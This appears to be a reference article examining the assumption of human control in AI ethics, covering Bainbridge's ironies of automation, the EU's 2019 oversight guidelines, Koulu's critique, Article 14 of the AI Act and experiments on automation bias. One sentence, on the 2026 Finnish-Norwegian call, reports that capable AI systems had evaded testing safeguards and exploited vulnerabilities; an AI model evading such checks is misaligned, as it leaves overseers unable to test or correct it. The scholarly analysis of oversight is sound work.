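# The assumption of human control in AI ethics and its critics

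## What the premise of human control says and why AI ethics relies on it

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most of its frameworks rest on the premise of human control, which is that people can direct AI systems, will remain able to, and ought to.

Bank lending is an everyday example. A scoring program processes an application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer can accept the recommendation or override it. The bank therefore describes the decision as the officer's, and an applicant who complains can speak to a person who looked at the file. But the officer may not know why the program scored the applicant so low, and may have thirty more files to get through before lunch. And if the program predicts defaults better than the officer does, it is hard to say on what grounds the officer should overrule it.

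Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how technologies and societies shape each other, have asked whether the premise is true, what it hides and whom it serves. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have joined them. These critics argue that a rule or a job title can put a person in charge of an AI system without giving that person any control, though few of them want to leave AI systems unsupervised.

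### Five claims inside the premise

People who rely on the premise tend to state it as a single claim, but it contains at least five, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others. This division is original to this reference.

1. Humans and machines are separable actors, so that a person can stand outside a system and direct it.
2. The human can understand what the system is doing and intervene in time.
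3. Whoever controls the system should answer for the result.
4. Control will last as systems improve.
5. Human control is good, and a system under it is more acceptable than one without it.

An observer at the bank could find out whether the loan officer understands the scores. That finding should affect whether the officer ought to answer for a wrongful refusal, but observation alone cannot settle the question. Someone can also accept part of the premise and doubt the rest. For example, researchers who warn that people may lose control of AI typically think control is very good and doubt only that it will last.

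### How widespread the premise is

In the best-known count, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues sorted the contents of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies into eight themes. "Human control of technology" appeared in 69 per cent of the documents. It was one of the less common themes, as fairness appeared in every document and accountability in 97 per cent.

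That figure counts only the documents that state the premise explicitly. In *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, Héder (2020) argues that anyone who writes a guideline already believes three things: that technology matters enormously in people's lives, that its effects are not always welcome, and that people can control it. Without the last belief, there would be no reason to write a guideline. On this view, the premise extends well beyond the 25 documents.

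Héder also thinks AI makes the belief harder to maintain. A self-driving car is meant to take over control of the driving. Its makers and passengers still expect to control it in the sense of avoiding outcomes they do not want, but nobody can list all of those outcomes in advance. He calls this tension "almost paradoxical" but finds it much weaker in older, less autonomous programs such as traditional chess engines. Timing adds to the problem, and here he cites the dilemma David Collingridge described around 1980: early in a technology's life, regulators know too little to choose the right rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is too well established to change.

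The texts state the premise in different ways. The "Human Control" principle in the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, says that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, in pursuit of goals that people have chosen. In 2019 the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", and in a 2024 revision they added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that threatens undue harm. UNESCO's member states went further in their 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which allows people to cede control in limited contexts but says that the decision to do so stays with humans and that, as a rule, nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to an AI system.

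A recent official version of the premise is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb launched with the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September 2026. The two leaders wrote that AI must remain under human guidance, supervision and control, according to Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), counted 22 endorsers at the launch, including the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission. The United States and China were absent, and the declaration is not binding. Campaigners had used similar language in March, when groups as far apart politically as the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*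 (2026), a text "for keeping humans in charge".

In 2017 the Asilomar signatories more or less took the ability to control AI for granted and discussed how people should use it. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories wrote the 2026 call after capable systems had evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, and they asked governments to secure the control that they no longer took for granted. The civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch objected that they had misplaced the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, whom cash.ch quoted in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, said that people are losing control over the companies that make the technology, and that the European Union and the United States could already act against those companies under existing law. He accepts that control is good but disputes the idea that "humans" in general have it or lack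 it.

### Four reasons for keeping a person in charge

The most practical reason is responsibility. Courts deal with persons, human or corporate, and cannot usefully fine or imprison a program. UNESCO's member states similarly argued that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and that it must always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) treats this reason as instrumental because it starts from what liability rules require. The reason is weak if the loan officer had no real power over the outcome, because naming the officer as responsible then gives the applicant someone to blame without fixing the cause of the error.

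Other writers appeal to autonomy and dignity. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argued in 2019 that the law should protect what is "incomputable" about a person. A program that scores loan applicants can use only what someone has turned into data, which leaves out part of who they are. She therefore stresses people's ability to contest automated decisions about themselves. Her argument supports human involvement, but it mainly concerns the applicant, who might have no way to object even if the bank employed a conscientious overseer.

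A third ground for human control is legitimacy. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that a decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that reliance on algorithms threatens both. This requirement seems much stronger in some settings than in others. Koulu contrasts ranking search results with deciding refugee status, where the state enforces the outcome and the person affected is entitled to the protections of the rule of law. She also remarks that legal scholars often treat human involvement as indispensable without explaining at length why.

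The last reason is public trust. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". This is a prediction about public attitudes, not about whether the human makes the system safer. Airline passengers may be glad of a pilot in the cockpit even if the pilot could not recover from a particular failure. Such trust is a reason to have a person present and visible, but not a reason to think that the person is in control.

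### Dividing the work: the Fitts list and Apollo

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, a former US Air Force officer, edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained 11 statements about what humans and machines each do better. According to these statements, humans were better at perception, judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, while machines were better in speed, power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Engineers came to call the scheme the Fitts list, or HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at". A designer could use it to assign each task in a system to a human or a machine.

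The list was a reasonable account of the machines of 1951. Koulu objects that policymakers still reason with it, although researchers have criticised it for decades as static and for ignoring the organisation in which the work happens. The list also treats humans and machines as separate parties with separate talents, which is the first of the five claims. Later researchers asked how people and machines work together, and from the 1980s designers spoke of "human-centred design", which led to today's human-centred AI. Koulu doubts that the new name reflected much change in approach.

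The phrase "human in the loop", which policymakers now use for human authority over a machine, comes from the same military and aviation research and originally described a human as a component of the machine. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces it to work on control loops, the circuits in which a device measures and corrects its own error. The engineers Birmingham and Taylor, writing in 1954 about problems such as aiming missiles, treated the human operator as one part of the loop. Because people adapt, they can make up for a poor design, but their behaviour is hard to put into an equation. Birmingham and Taylor therefore wanted the operator's task to be as simple as possible, ideally "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and the operator to be replaced by a mechanical part wherever feasible. They mentioned a human who monitors the machine for safety as a separate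 matter.

NASA's Apollo programme gave the human a grander role. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell describes how the programme kept its astronauts "overtly and visibly in command with their hands on a stick". He calls this a well-articulated technical philosophy that also served a political purpose. The United States wanted to show that a skilled, self-reliant hero still had a place in a world of impersonal machines, especially in contrast to a Soviet programme that Americans considered over-automated. This doesn't mean the astronauts' control was a sham, but a good engineering reason and a wish to be seen in control can support the same design, and an observer then has trouble telling how much each influenced it.

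### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the human after engineers have automated everything they can. Her paper, "Ironies of Automation," deals mainly with process industries, such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

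She begins with a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and wants to eliminate them. The designer makes errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. They consist mostly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

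Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may do the same. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

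Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Operators can also lack short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such feel and must act on very little information.

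Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

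Her most serious irony is that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the decisions can be fully specified, the computer makes them faster, and takes more variables into account, than a person can follow in real time. The operator can then only judge, at some higher level, whether the results look acceptable. If the engineers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis even for that, and the monitor, she writes, "has been given an impossible task".

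The argument about manual skill hardly applies to a loan officer, who, unlike a reactor operator, has no physical process to stabilise. The argument about checking applies almost unchanged. So does the argument about knowledge, because an officer who has never assessed an application without a score will find it hard to recognise a bad score.

Bainbridge drew on other researchers' studies, and their results were mixed. In one, operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another, an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, where the workload was high, but not on a single simple control task. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. She also suggested that engineers build automatic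 systems that fail obviously, and that decide at a pace and by methods a person can follow, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. She concluded that engineers should not build a process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Her argument is therefore that people can oversee automation if they are given the practice, the displays and the slower machine. She suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, would need the most spending on training. Later researchers have mostly added to her list of difficulties. Koulu mentions boredom, alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when it is wrong or to miss what it does not flag. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes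 a more favourable view of the operator. It restates Bainbridge's point that more advanced systems make the human contribution more crucial, and defends the variability of human behaviour as "an indispensable asset", whereas Birmingham and Taylor had wanted to remove this adaptability through engineering.

### Three degrees of oversight

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Writers on AI policy now distinguish three degrees of oversight, largely as the European Commission's expert group defined them in its 2019 ethics guidelines. A human *in the loop* can intervene in each decision, as the loan officer does when reviewing every application. A human *on the loop* monitors the system's operation, as a bank manager might by letting the program decide on its own, watching the pattern of refusals and stepping in when it looks wrong. A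 human *in command* decides whether and how to use the system, as the bank's directors do when they adopt the program for small loans and forbid it for mortgages.

A person can have one of these three kinds of control without the others. Directors may be fully in command of a program whose individual decisions nobody reads. A loan officer may read every decision but have no say over whether the bank uses the program. The difficulties Bainbridge describes most affect people in and on the loop, who must notice a fault and respond to it. People in command have more time, but they need the authority to refuse a system and good enough information to judge when they should.

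Not everyone uses the terms in this way. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 papers connected with the EU's AI Act and treats in-the-loop and on-the-loop as two dimensions of a system's level of automation, which it describes as a spectrum. Anderson and Fort found so many incompatible uses since the 1950s that they would rather abandon the terms. Their deeper criticism is that all three of the 2019 definitions place the human outside the system, steering or watching it, and leave out the older sense in which the human is part of it. The loan officer is arguably both outside the system and part of it, because the bank's procedure needs an officer's signature in much the same way as it needs a score.

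### How STS examines an assumption

STS emerged in the 1970s from the history, philosophy and sociology of science. Its researchers often spend months in laboratories, control rooms or hospital wards, recording what people and machines do there, which may differ a good deal from the manual. They tend to distrust any account in which a technology arrives from outside and society then reacts to it. Bruno Latour, one of the field's best-known figures, argued that technical objects contain human choices and purposes that their users then forget. The bank's program contains a record of earlier lending decisions, a programmer's choice of what to count, and the directors' view of how much risk to take. When the loan officer disagrees with "the machine", the officer is also disagreeing with all of those people.

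An STS scholar can examine an assumption such as the premise of human control by comparing it with practice or, as Anderson and Fort did, by tracing where its terms came from. Koulu, a legal scholar, borrows another method from the policy theorist Carol Bacchi and infers from a proposed solution what problem policymakers thought they were solving. Human-factors research had long documented how badly people supervise automation, so Koulu sees two possible explanations for putting a human in charge. Either policymakers hold false beliefs about what an overseer can do, or the overseer serves some other purpose, such as making the decision legitimate. She draws on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who wrote in 2003 of "human pretensions of control over technological systems". Bacchi's method can reveal the assumptions behind a policy but cannot show that the policy is mistaken. To show that, Koulu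 relies on Bainbridge and the researchers who followed her.

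## The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and what they assume about the human overseer

The three degrees of human oversight come from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent advisory body set up by the European Commission, wrote the guidelines before the European Union had a law on AI. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). AlgorithmWatch's response to the consultation, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, relayed complaints that business interests dominated the group and that its members, who met in 14 parallel working groups, had too little time to deliberate.

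Companies and public bodies adopt the Guidelines voluntarily. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list "human agency and oversight" among its key requirements. Agency means that a system should support its users' own decisions and fundamental rights. Oversight means that a person can step in, whether in the loop, on the loop or in command.

The group wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It is impossible in a fraud filter that checks thousands of card payments a second, and undesirable in anti-lock brakes, which would have to wait for the driver's approval. For such systems the group set a condition, which Koulu quotes in full, that other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The group also wanted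 public enforcers to be able to oversee systems within their remit.

The group added an assessment list for people who build and deploy AI. It covers how much human involvement there is, who the overseer is, and when and with what tools that person can intervene. It also covers how the organisation would detect and respond to trouble in a more autonomous system, and whether there is a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. The word "safely" matters because switching off a car's steering software at speed would be dangerous, whereas the bank can pause its scoring program with little disruption. In either case, a stop button is useful only if the overseer knows when to press it.

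EU law already included the idea of a right to a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, but even then a person can generally demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The legal scholar Maja Brkan, whom Koulu cites, argues that to satisfy this rule the human must have the authority and the capability to change the outcome, not just rubber-stamp it.

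### Reading a policy backwards

Koulu wanted to know what problem human oversight was supposed to solve. She read the Guidelines alongside two Commission documents. The strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, from spring 2018, announced that ethics guidelines would follow. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2019, repeated the expert group's recommendations on oversight almost word for word.

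Koulu borrows Carol Bacchi's method, "What's the Problem Represented to Be?", which is based on the idea that what people propose to do about something shows what they think is wrong with it. Suppose customers complain about the bank's refusals, and the bank hires more loan officers to review them. The bank is treating the problem as a shortage of human attention, rather than as bad data or a lending policy that shuts out people with irregular incomes.

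After identifying the problem that the proposal presupposes, the analyst asks what the proposal takes for granted, what it leaves unsaid and whether the problem could be described differently. Finally, the analyst asks the same questions about the analysis itself. The method examines the proposal, not its drafters' private beliefs, so Koulu can draw only limited conclusions about their motives.

Koulu finds that the three documents describe more than one problem. The Commission's 2018 strategy focuses mainly on a lack of trust and accountability. The expert group then warned that people might be slow to adopt AI systems that were not demonstrably trustworthy, and that society might miss out on large benefits as a result. As she reads this, the crucial problem is that people might not use AI. In the parts on oversight, however, she finds AI presented as a threat to human autonomy, which needs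 protection. Governments are therefore meant to promote the same technology that humans are meant to restrain.

### The method on one short passage

In a passage of the Guidelines that Koulu quotes, the expert group wrote that "AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". A few lines later it recommended design that leaves people a meaningful choice, and added that this "means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems".

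The guidelines propose oversight as the solution, which assumes that the problem is something an overseer could notice and stop, presumably a system that has started to herd people. But a delivery company might buy scheduling software specifically to pressure couriers into taking late shifts. The software would be herding the couriers, yet a supervisor who watched it all day would see it working correctly. The guidelines' sentence about herding has "AI systems" as its grammatical subject and leaves out the company that uses them.

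The passage also treats humans and machines as separate parties, as the Fitts list did, and the group referred to an "allocation of functions" between them. Someone who saw the problem as the employer's power over the couriers would probably look to labour law before human oversight.

This reading is a little ungenerous. The group wrote "unjustifiably", so it must have expected somebody to give reasons. A rule that design should leave people a meaningful choice would also count against the courier software if anyone enforced it, though the passage does not indicate who would.

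### What Koulu finds in the three documents

Koulu examines the verbs used to describe AI. In the 2018 strategy, AI systems "display intelligent behavior" and AI technologies "require data to improve their performance". The Commission could have written that developers use machine-learning techniques that need data. In the Guidelines, AI systems may exploit subconscious processes to manipulate people. Programmers, system architects and the organisations that buy the systems hardly appear, so the technology seems to develop and cause harm by itself.

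Koulu thinks this wording affects which remedies come to mind. If the harm comes from a product, product liability and data protection seem like the natural areas of law to use, and the Commission discussed both, among others. It left out competition law, tax law and administrative law, although competition law in particular could influence how companies develop AI. The wording also makes AI seem newer than it is. Koulu says the documents present AI as a tidal wave for which people must brace themselves. In her view, this cuts the debate off from what organisations learned when they brought computers into their decision-making in the 1960s and 1980s.

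The guidelines describe the human overseer only in the abstract. Koulu finds no discussion of whether overseers can do the job, what expertise they need or what criteria they should use to decide when to intervene. A bank using the assessment list for loan scoring would be led to name the loan officer as overseer and provide a way to override the score but, on her account, not to ask how many files the officer has to read in a morning.

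Bainbridge and the researchers who followed her had been asking such questions for decades, but Koulu finds little trace of their work in the documents. She also cites the sociologist Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems arise from combinations of failures, so no simple design choice can prevent them all. Adding a human overseer is one such choice. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, whom Koulu also cites, observed in 2015 that lawmakers faced with a problem of automation tend simply to add or remove a human, and that this backfires. The Commission promised more money for research on human-machine interaction, but only at the end of the last of the three documents.

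### Why keep an overseer who may not be able to oversee?

Koulu explains the popularity of human oversight using Jasanoff's phrase "pretensions of control", meaning claims to a power that humans may not have. The phrase prompts her to ask first whether human control is feasible, and then whether ethics guidelines repeat the pretension. She concludes that they do, and that policymakers use human control to justify more automation.

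The bank's directors might find it hard to get approval for a program that refuses loans by itself. They will find it easier if a loan officer signs each refusal, even if the officer almost never disagrees with the program. The signature then makes more automation possible but does little to control it.

Koulu traces the appeal of the human overseer to the way law works rather than to bad faith. Because law deals only with persons, human or corporate, people have traditionally considered a decision justified when a human made it, even if an organisation's internal routines produced the result. She accepts that this attachment to human decision-makers isn't arbitrary, because legal decisions have to be justified as well as correct. But she worries that people may treat a decision as justified because it has a human overseer, even if that person doesn't actually oversee it.

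Another part of her explanation is that a legal right to human oversight, with some software to implement it, requires fairly easy political choices. Arguing about the power of the companies and agencies that use AI is much harder.

### Inevitable technology and expert remedies

Others had read ethics guidelines in this way before Koulu, and the EU's were not the only ones open to such criticism. In 2019, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* analysed seven prominent statements of AI values to find out what their writers treated as common sense. The statements came from bodies including OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (set up by large technology companies) and Axon (which makes Tasers and police body cameras). The most recent dated from May 2018, so the EU Guidelines were not among them.

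One shared assumption was that AI is coming whatever anyone does and will replace many human jobs and decisions. Another was that people are still responsible for AI because they build it. Greene and colleagues think the documents reconcile the two by giving the responsibility to experts, who design and sometimes supervise the technology. The Partnership on AI separated "experts" from "other stakeholders", and the researchers summarise the difference this way: "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them."

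None of the seven statements offered "not building" as a real alternative, which left only the question of how to build AI well. The Toronto Declaration, which human-rights groups drafted, came closest by advising companies to consider not deploying a system if the risk of discrimination is too high. Axon's chief executive said it would be naive to deny police the new technology, and the company's ethics board had no power to veto its plans.

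Seven statements are a small sample, and the experts whom Greene and colleagues describe are not quite the EU's overseers, since they shape the technology during development, whereas a loan officer watches a program that the bank has already bought. But both arrangements leave out most of the people whom the system affects. The EU group went further than most of the seven statements, because a human in command may decide not to use a system in a particular situation. But that decision belongs to whoever runs the system, not to the couriers or the bank's applicants.

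In *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind*, Prietl (2021), a sociologist in Linz, examined 16 AI ethics initiatives from companies, governments, researchers and civil society. She chose them from AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which had 160 entries in the summer of 2020. She objects that the initiatives address a self-sufficient person who decides what to do on moral grounds, and largely ignore the institutions and hierarchies in which that person acts. They then treat harms as isolated errors, of a machine or a human, that experts can fix. If they deal with inequality at all, they usually reduce it to equal treatment.

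Prietl's best example is an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that estimates each job-seeker's chances of finding work and sorts people into three groups with different access to support. In her account, several things combine to put someone in the bottom group. The government wanted to spend efficiently, the statisticians drew the group boundaries to maximise overall accuracy, and mothers and older people had already had a harder time in the labour market. Even an attentive caseworker who checked one of these classifications might find no error in it and still be looking at an unfair result, so human oversight of individual decisions offers little help here.

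Prietl concludes that ethics guidelines essentially preserve existing power. Her evidence supports only the narrower claim that the guidelines rarely question that power. She acknowledges a dispute over whether guidelines influence developers at all. If they don't, they could preserve power only by occupying public debate, and analyzing their text can't show how much they do that.

Prietl and Koulu both reject the picture of a machine on one side and a human controller on the other. They may seem to disagree about machines, since Koulu objects when policymakers describe AI as an actor, while Prietl draws on theorists who say that objects can act. But those theorists mean that people and things produce results together, and Koulu wants policymakers to pay attention to such arrangements.

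### How much of Koulu's case survives

The expert group treats human oversight as one safeguard among several, and someone in command can decide not to use the system at all. The group demands more testing and stricter governance where oversight is weak, and it admits that constant intervention is often impossible. Both points contradict Koulu's claim that the Guidelines imply human control is all that ethical AI needs. She reports them but gives them little weight.

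Koulu's point about missing humans also needs qualifying. She herself quotes the group's statement that trust must extend to AI systems "and the human beings behind them", and the group wrote its assessment list for those same people. The grammar is also weak evidence, since a rule that toys must not contain lead is still understood to bind the people who make them. The wording matters more in the choice of remedies, where she can point to whole areas of law that the Commission left out.

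A defender of the Guidelines could also reply that they state aims, and that saying people should oversee AI does not imply that they succeed. This defence works for much of the text, but the group also made a claim about what oversight does, writing that it "helps ensuring that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy". Research on how people monitor machines is directly relevant to that claim.

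Koulu's criticism that nobody examined the overseer's abilities therefore still holds, and the group's best defence makes it more serious. If weak oversight calls for more testing, someone has to judge how strong the oversight is. A bank that counts a signature on every file as strong oversight will conclude that it can test the program less. The rule is sensible, but it leads to too little testing whenever an organisation overestimates its overseers, and Bainbridge explained in 1983 why that is easy to do.

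Koulu's claim that the overseer is there to make decisions legitimate is plausible but less secure. Policymakers may simply not have known the research. Bacchi's method can't settle that, though minutes of the expert group's meetings or interviews with its members might. Koulu also follows the last step of Bacchi's method by examining her own assumptions. She had assumed that oversight often fails in repetitive monitoring, and that "oversight" meant the work of operators, not designers. The documents were too abstract to confirm the second assumption.

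Koulu also worried about timing. She argued that once lawmakers make human oversight a legal right or duty, lawyers will discuss how to comply with it and find it much harder to ask whether it works. The Commission's new president, Ursula von der Leyen, had by then promised to propose a European approach to regulating AI within her first 100 days in office.

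## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the evidence on whether people can oversee AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act made human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, the step Koulu had worried about. High-risk uses include recruitment, decisions about public benefits and credit scoring of individuals, so the bank's loan program would count as high-risk.

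### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or tell the deployer which ones to put in place.

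The article then lists what an overseer should be able to do. A loan officer should be able to understand what the scoring program can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its scores correctly. The officer should also be able to disregard or reverse a score, decide not to use the program in a given case, and halt it safely. The officer should also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, a term the article takes from experimental psychology.

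The rules are stricter for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers allowed exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 26 covers deployers. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program and suspend it if the bank has reason to think it presents a risk.

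These articles partly answer Koulu's complaint that nobody had asked what an overseer needs. But neither limits how many files an officer may review in a morning or sets the share of the program's errors that the officer must catch. A bank could train, authorise and support an officer who still misses most of those errors. A regulator might object that such oversight is not "effective", but would have no required figure to judge it against.

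None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Six days before the first date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those dates still stood in early October 2026.

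### Automation bias and its two errors

Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, the officer approves a loan because the program recommends it, even though a letter in the file says the applicant has just lost their job. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. If the program normally flags suspicious documents, the officer may stop looking closely at the ones it does not flag and miss a forged payslip.

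The bank needs an officer who can tell good scores from bad ones. Overruling the program more often does not ensure better decisions, because people also reject good advice, a habit researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer who overruled every fifth score at random would look independent but would make the bank's decisions worse.

Expertise does not seem to give people the ability to recognise when AI is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper.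 They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, so an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive.

A more recent trial tested whether faulty AI advice misleads doctors even after training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85 per cent for the others. Without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, but the errors clearly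 still misled doctors who had taken it.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), ran an experiment closer to the situations covered by Article 14. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by an AI system. To avoid deceiving anyone with made-up candidates, they first recruited 528 real "applicants" from the general population of Italy and Germany.

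The applicants did two tasks. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, which stood in for performance in a job. They also decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that had grown to 300, which stood in for creditworthiness. On average they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train programs that predicted who would do well. For both hiring and lending, they built a "generic" version that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" version that did not. The generic versions strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

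In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 received no AI recommendations, 474 received recommendations from the fair version of the AI, and 477 received them from the generic version. Participants acting as recruiters earned money for each arithmetic problem that a chosen applicant had completed, and those acting as bankers earned whatever a chosen applicant had repaid.

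The screen showed the professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a woman's gender might appear with two minus signs beside it. The researchers also warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

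The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and its recommendations biased their choices against women and Italian applicants. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own preferences. According to the conference paper, bias by nationality did not fall. German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants Italian ones, even when the program ignored nationality.

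The researchers also tested whether even a fair program might help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a woman's work would score 7 and a man's 6, and an employer will hire the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With an accurate program, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without the program, the employer has to guess, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5 and hire her. The prejudice then changes the outcome only when the employer has the program. The researchers did not find this effect in their experiment, where participants' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

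The main finding is strong evidence against the idea that an overseer will notice and correct a discriminatory system. The professionals could see what the system was doing, had been warned about it and were free to overrule it. But they lacked the training and support that Article 26 would require, and those interviewed afterwards asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

The researchers measured the generic versions as about 91 or 92 per cent accurate and the fair ones as about 85 per cent, but warn that these figures may be too high because they had no separate test data. If the generic version really was more accurate, following it could pay better, so a participant who followed it may have been thinking about money rather than deferring to a machine. This makes the experiment a weaker test of automation bias, though arguably a better model of a bank. In the interviews and workshops,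 which involved only 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### Green's argument from 41 policies

Before the Act was final, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reached a more sweeping conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen say officials must keep their discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's proposal and the EU's 2019 guidelines, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

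He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around by adding a person who approves everything. Policies that rely on discretion assume that officials will use it well, but police officers in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

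Under the policies that call for meaningful oversight, the overseer should generally have the authority to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that the judges already had that authority, that explanations often increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists even after training. He also repeats Bainbridge's irony that people are asked to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

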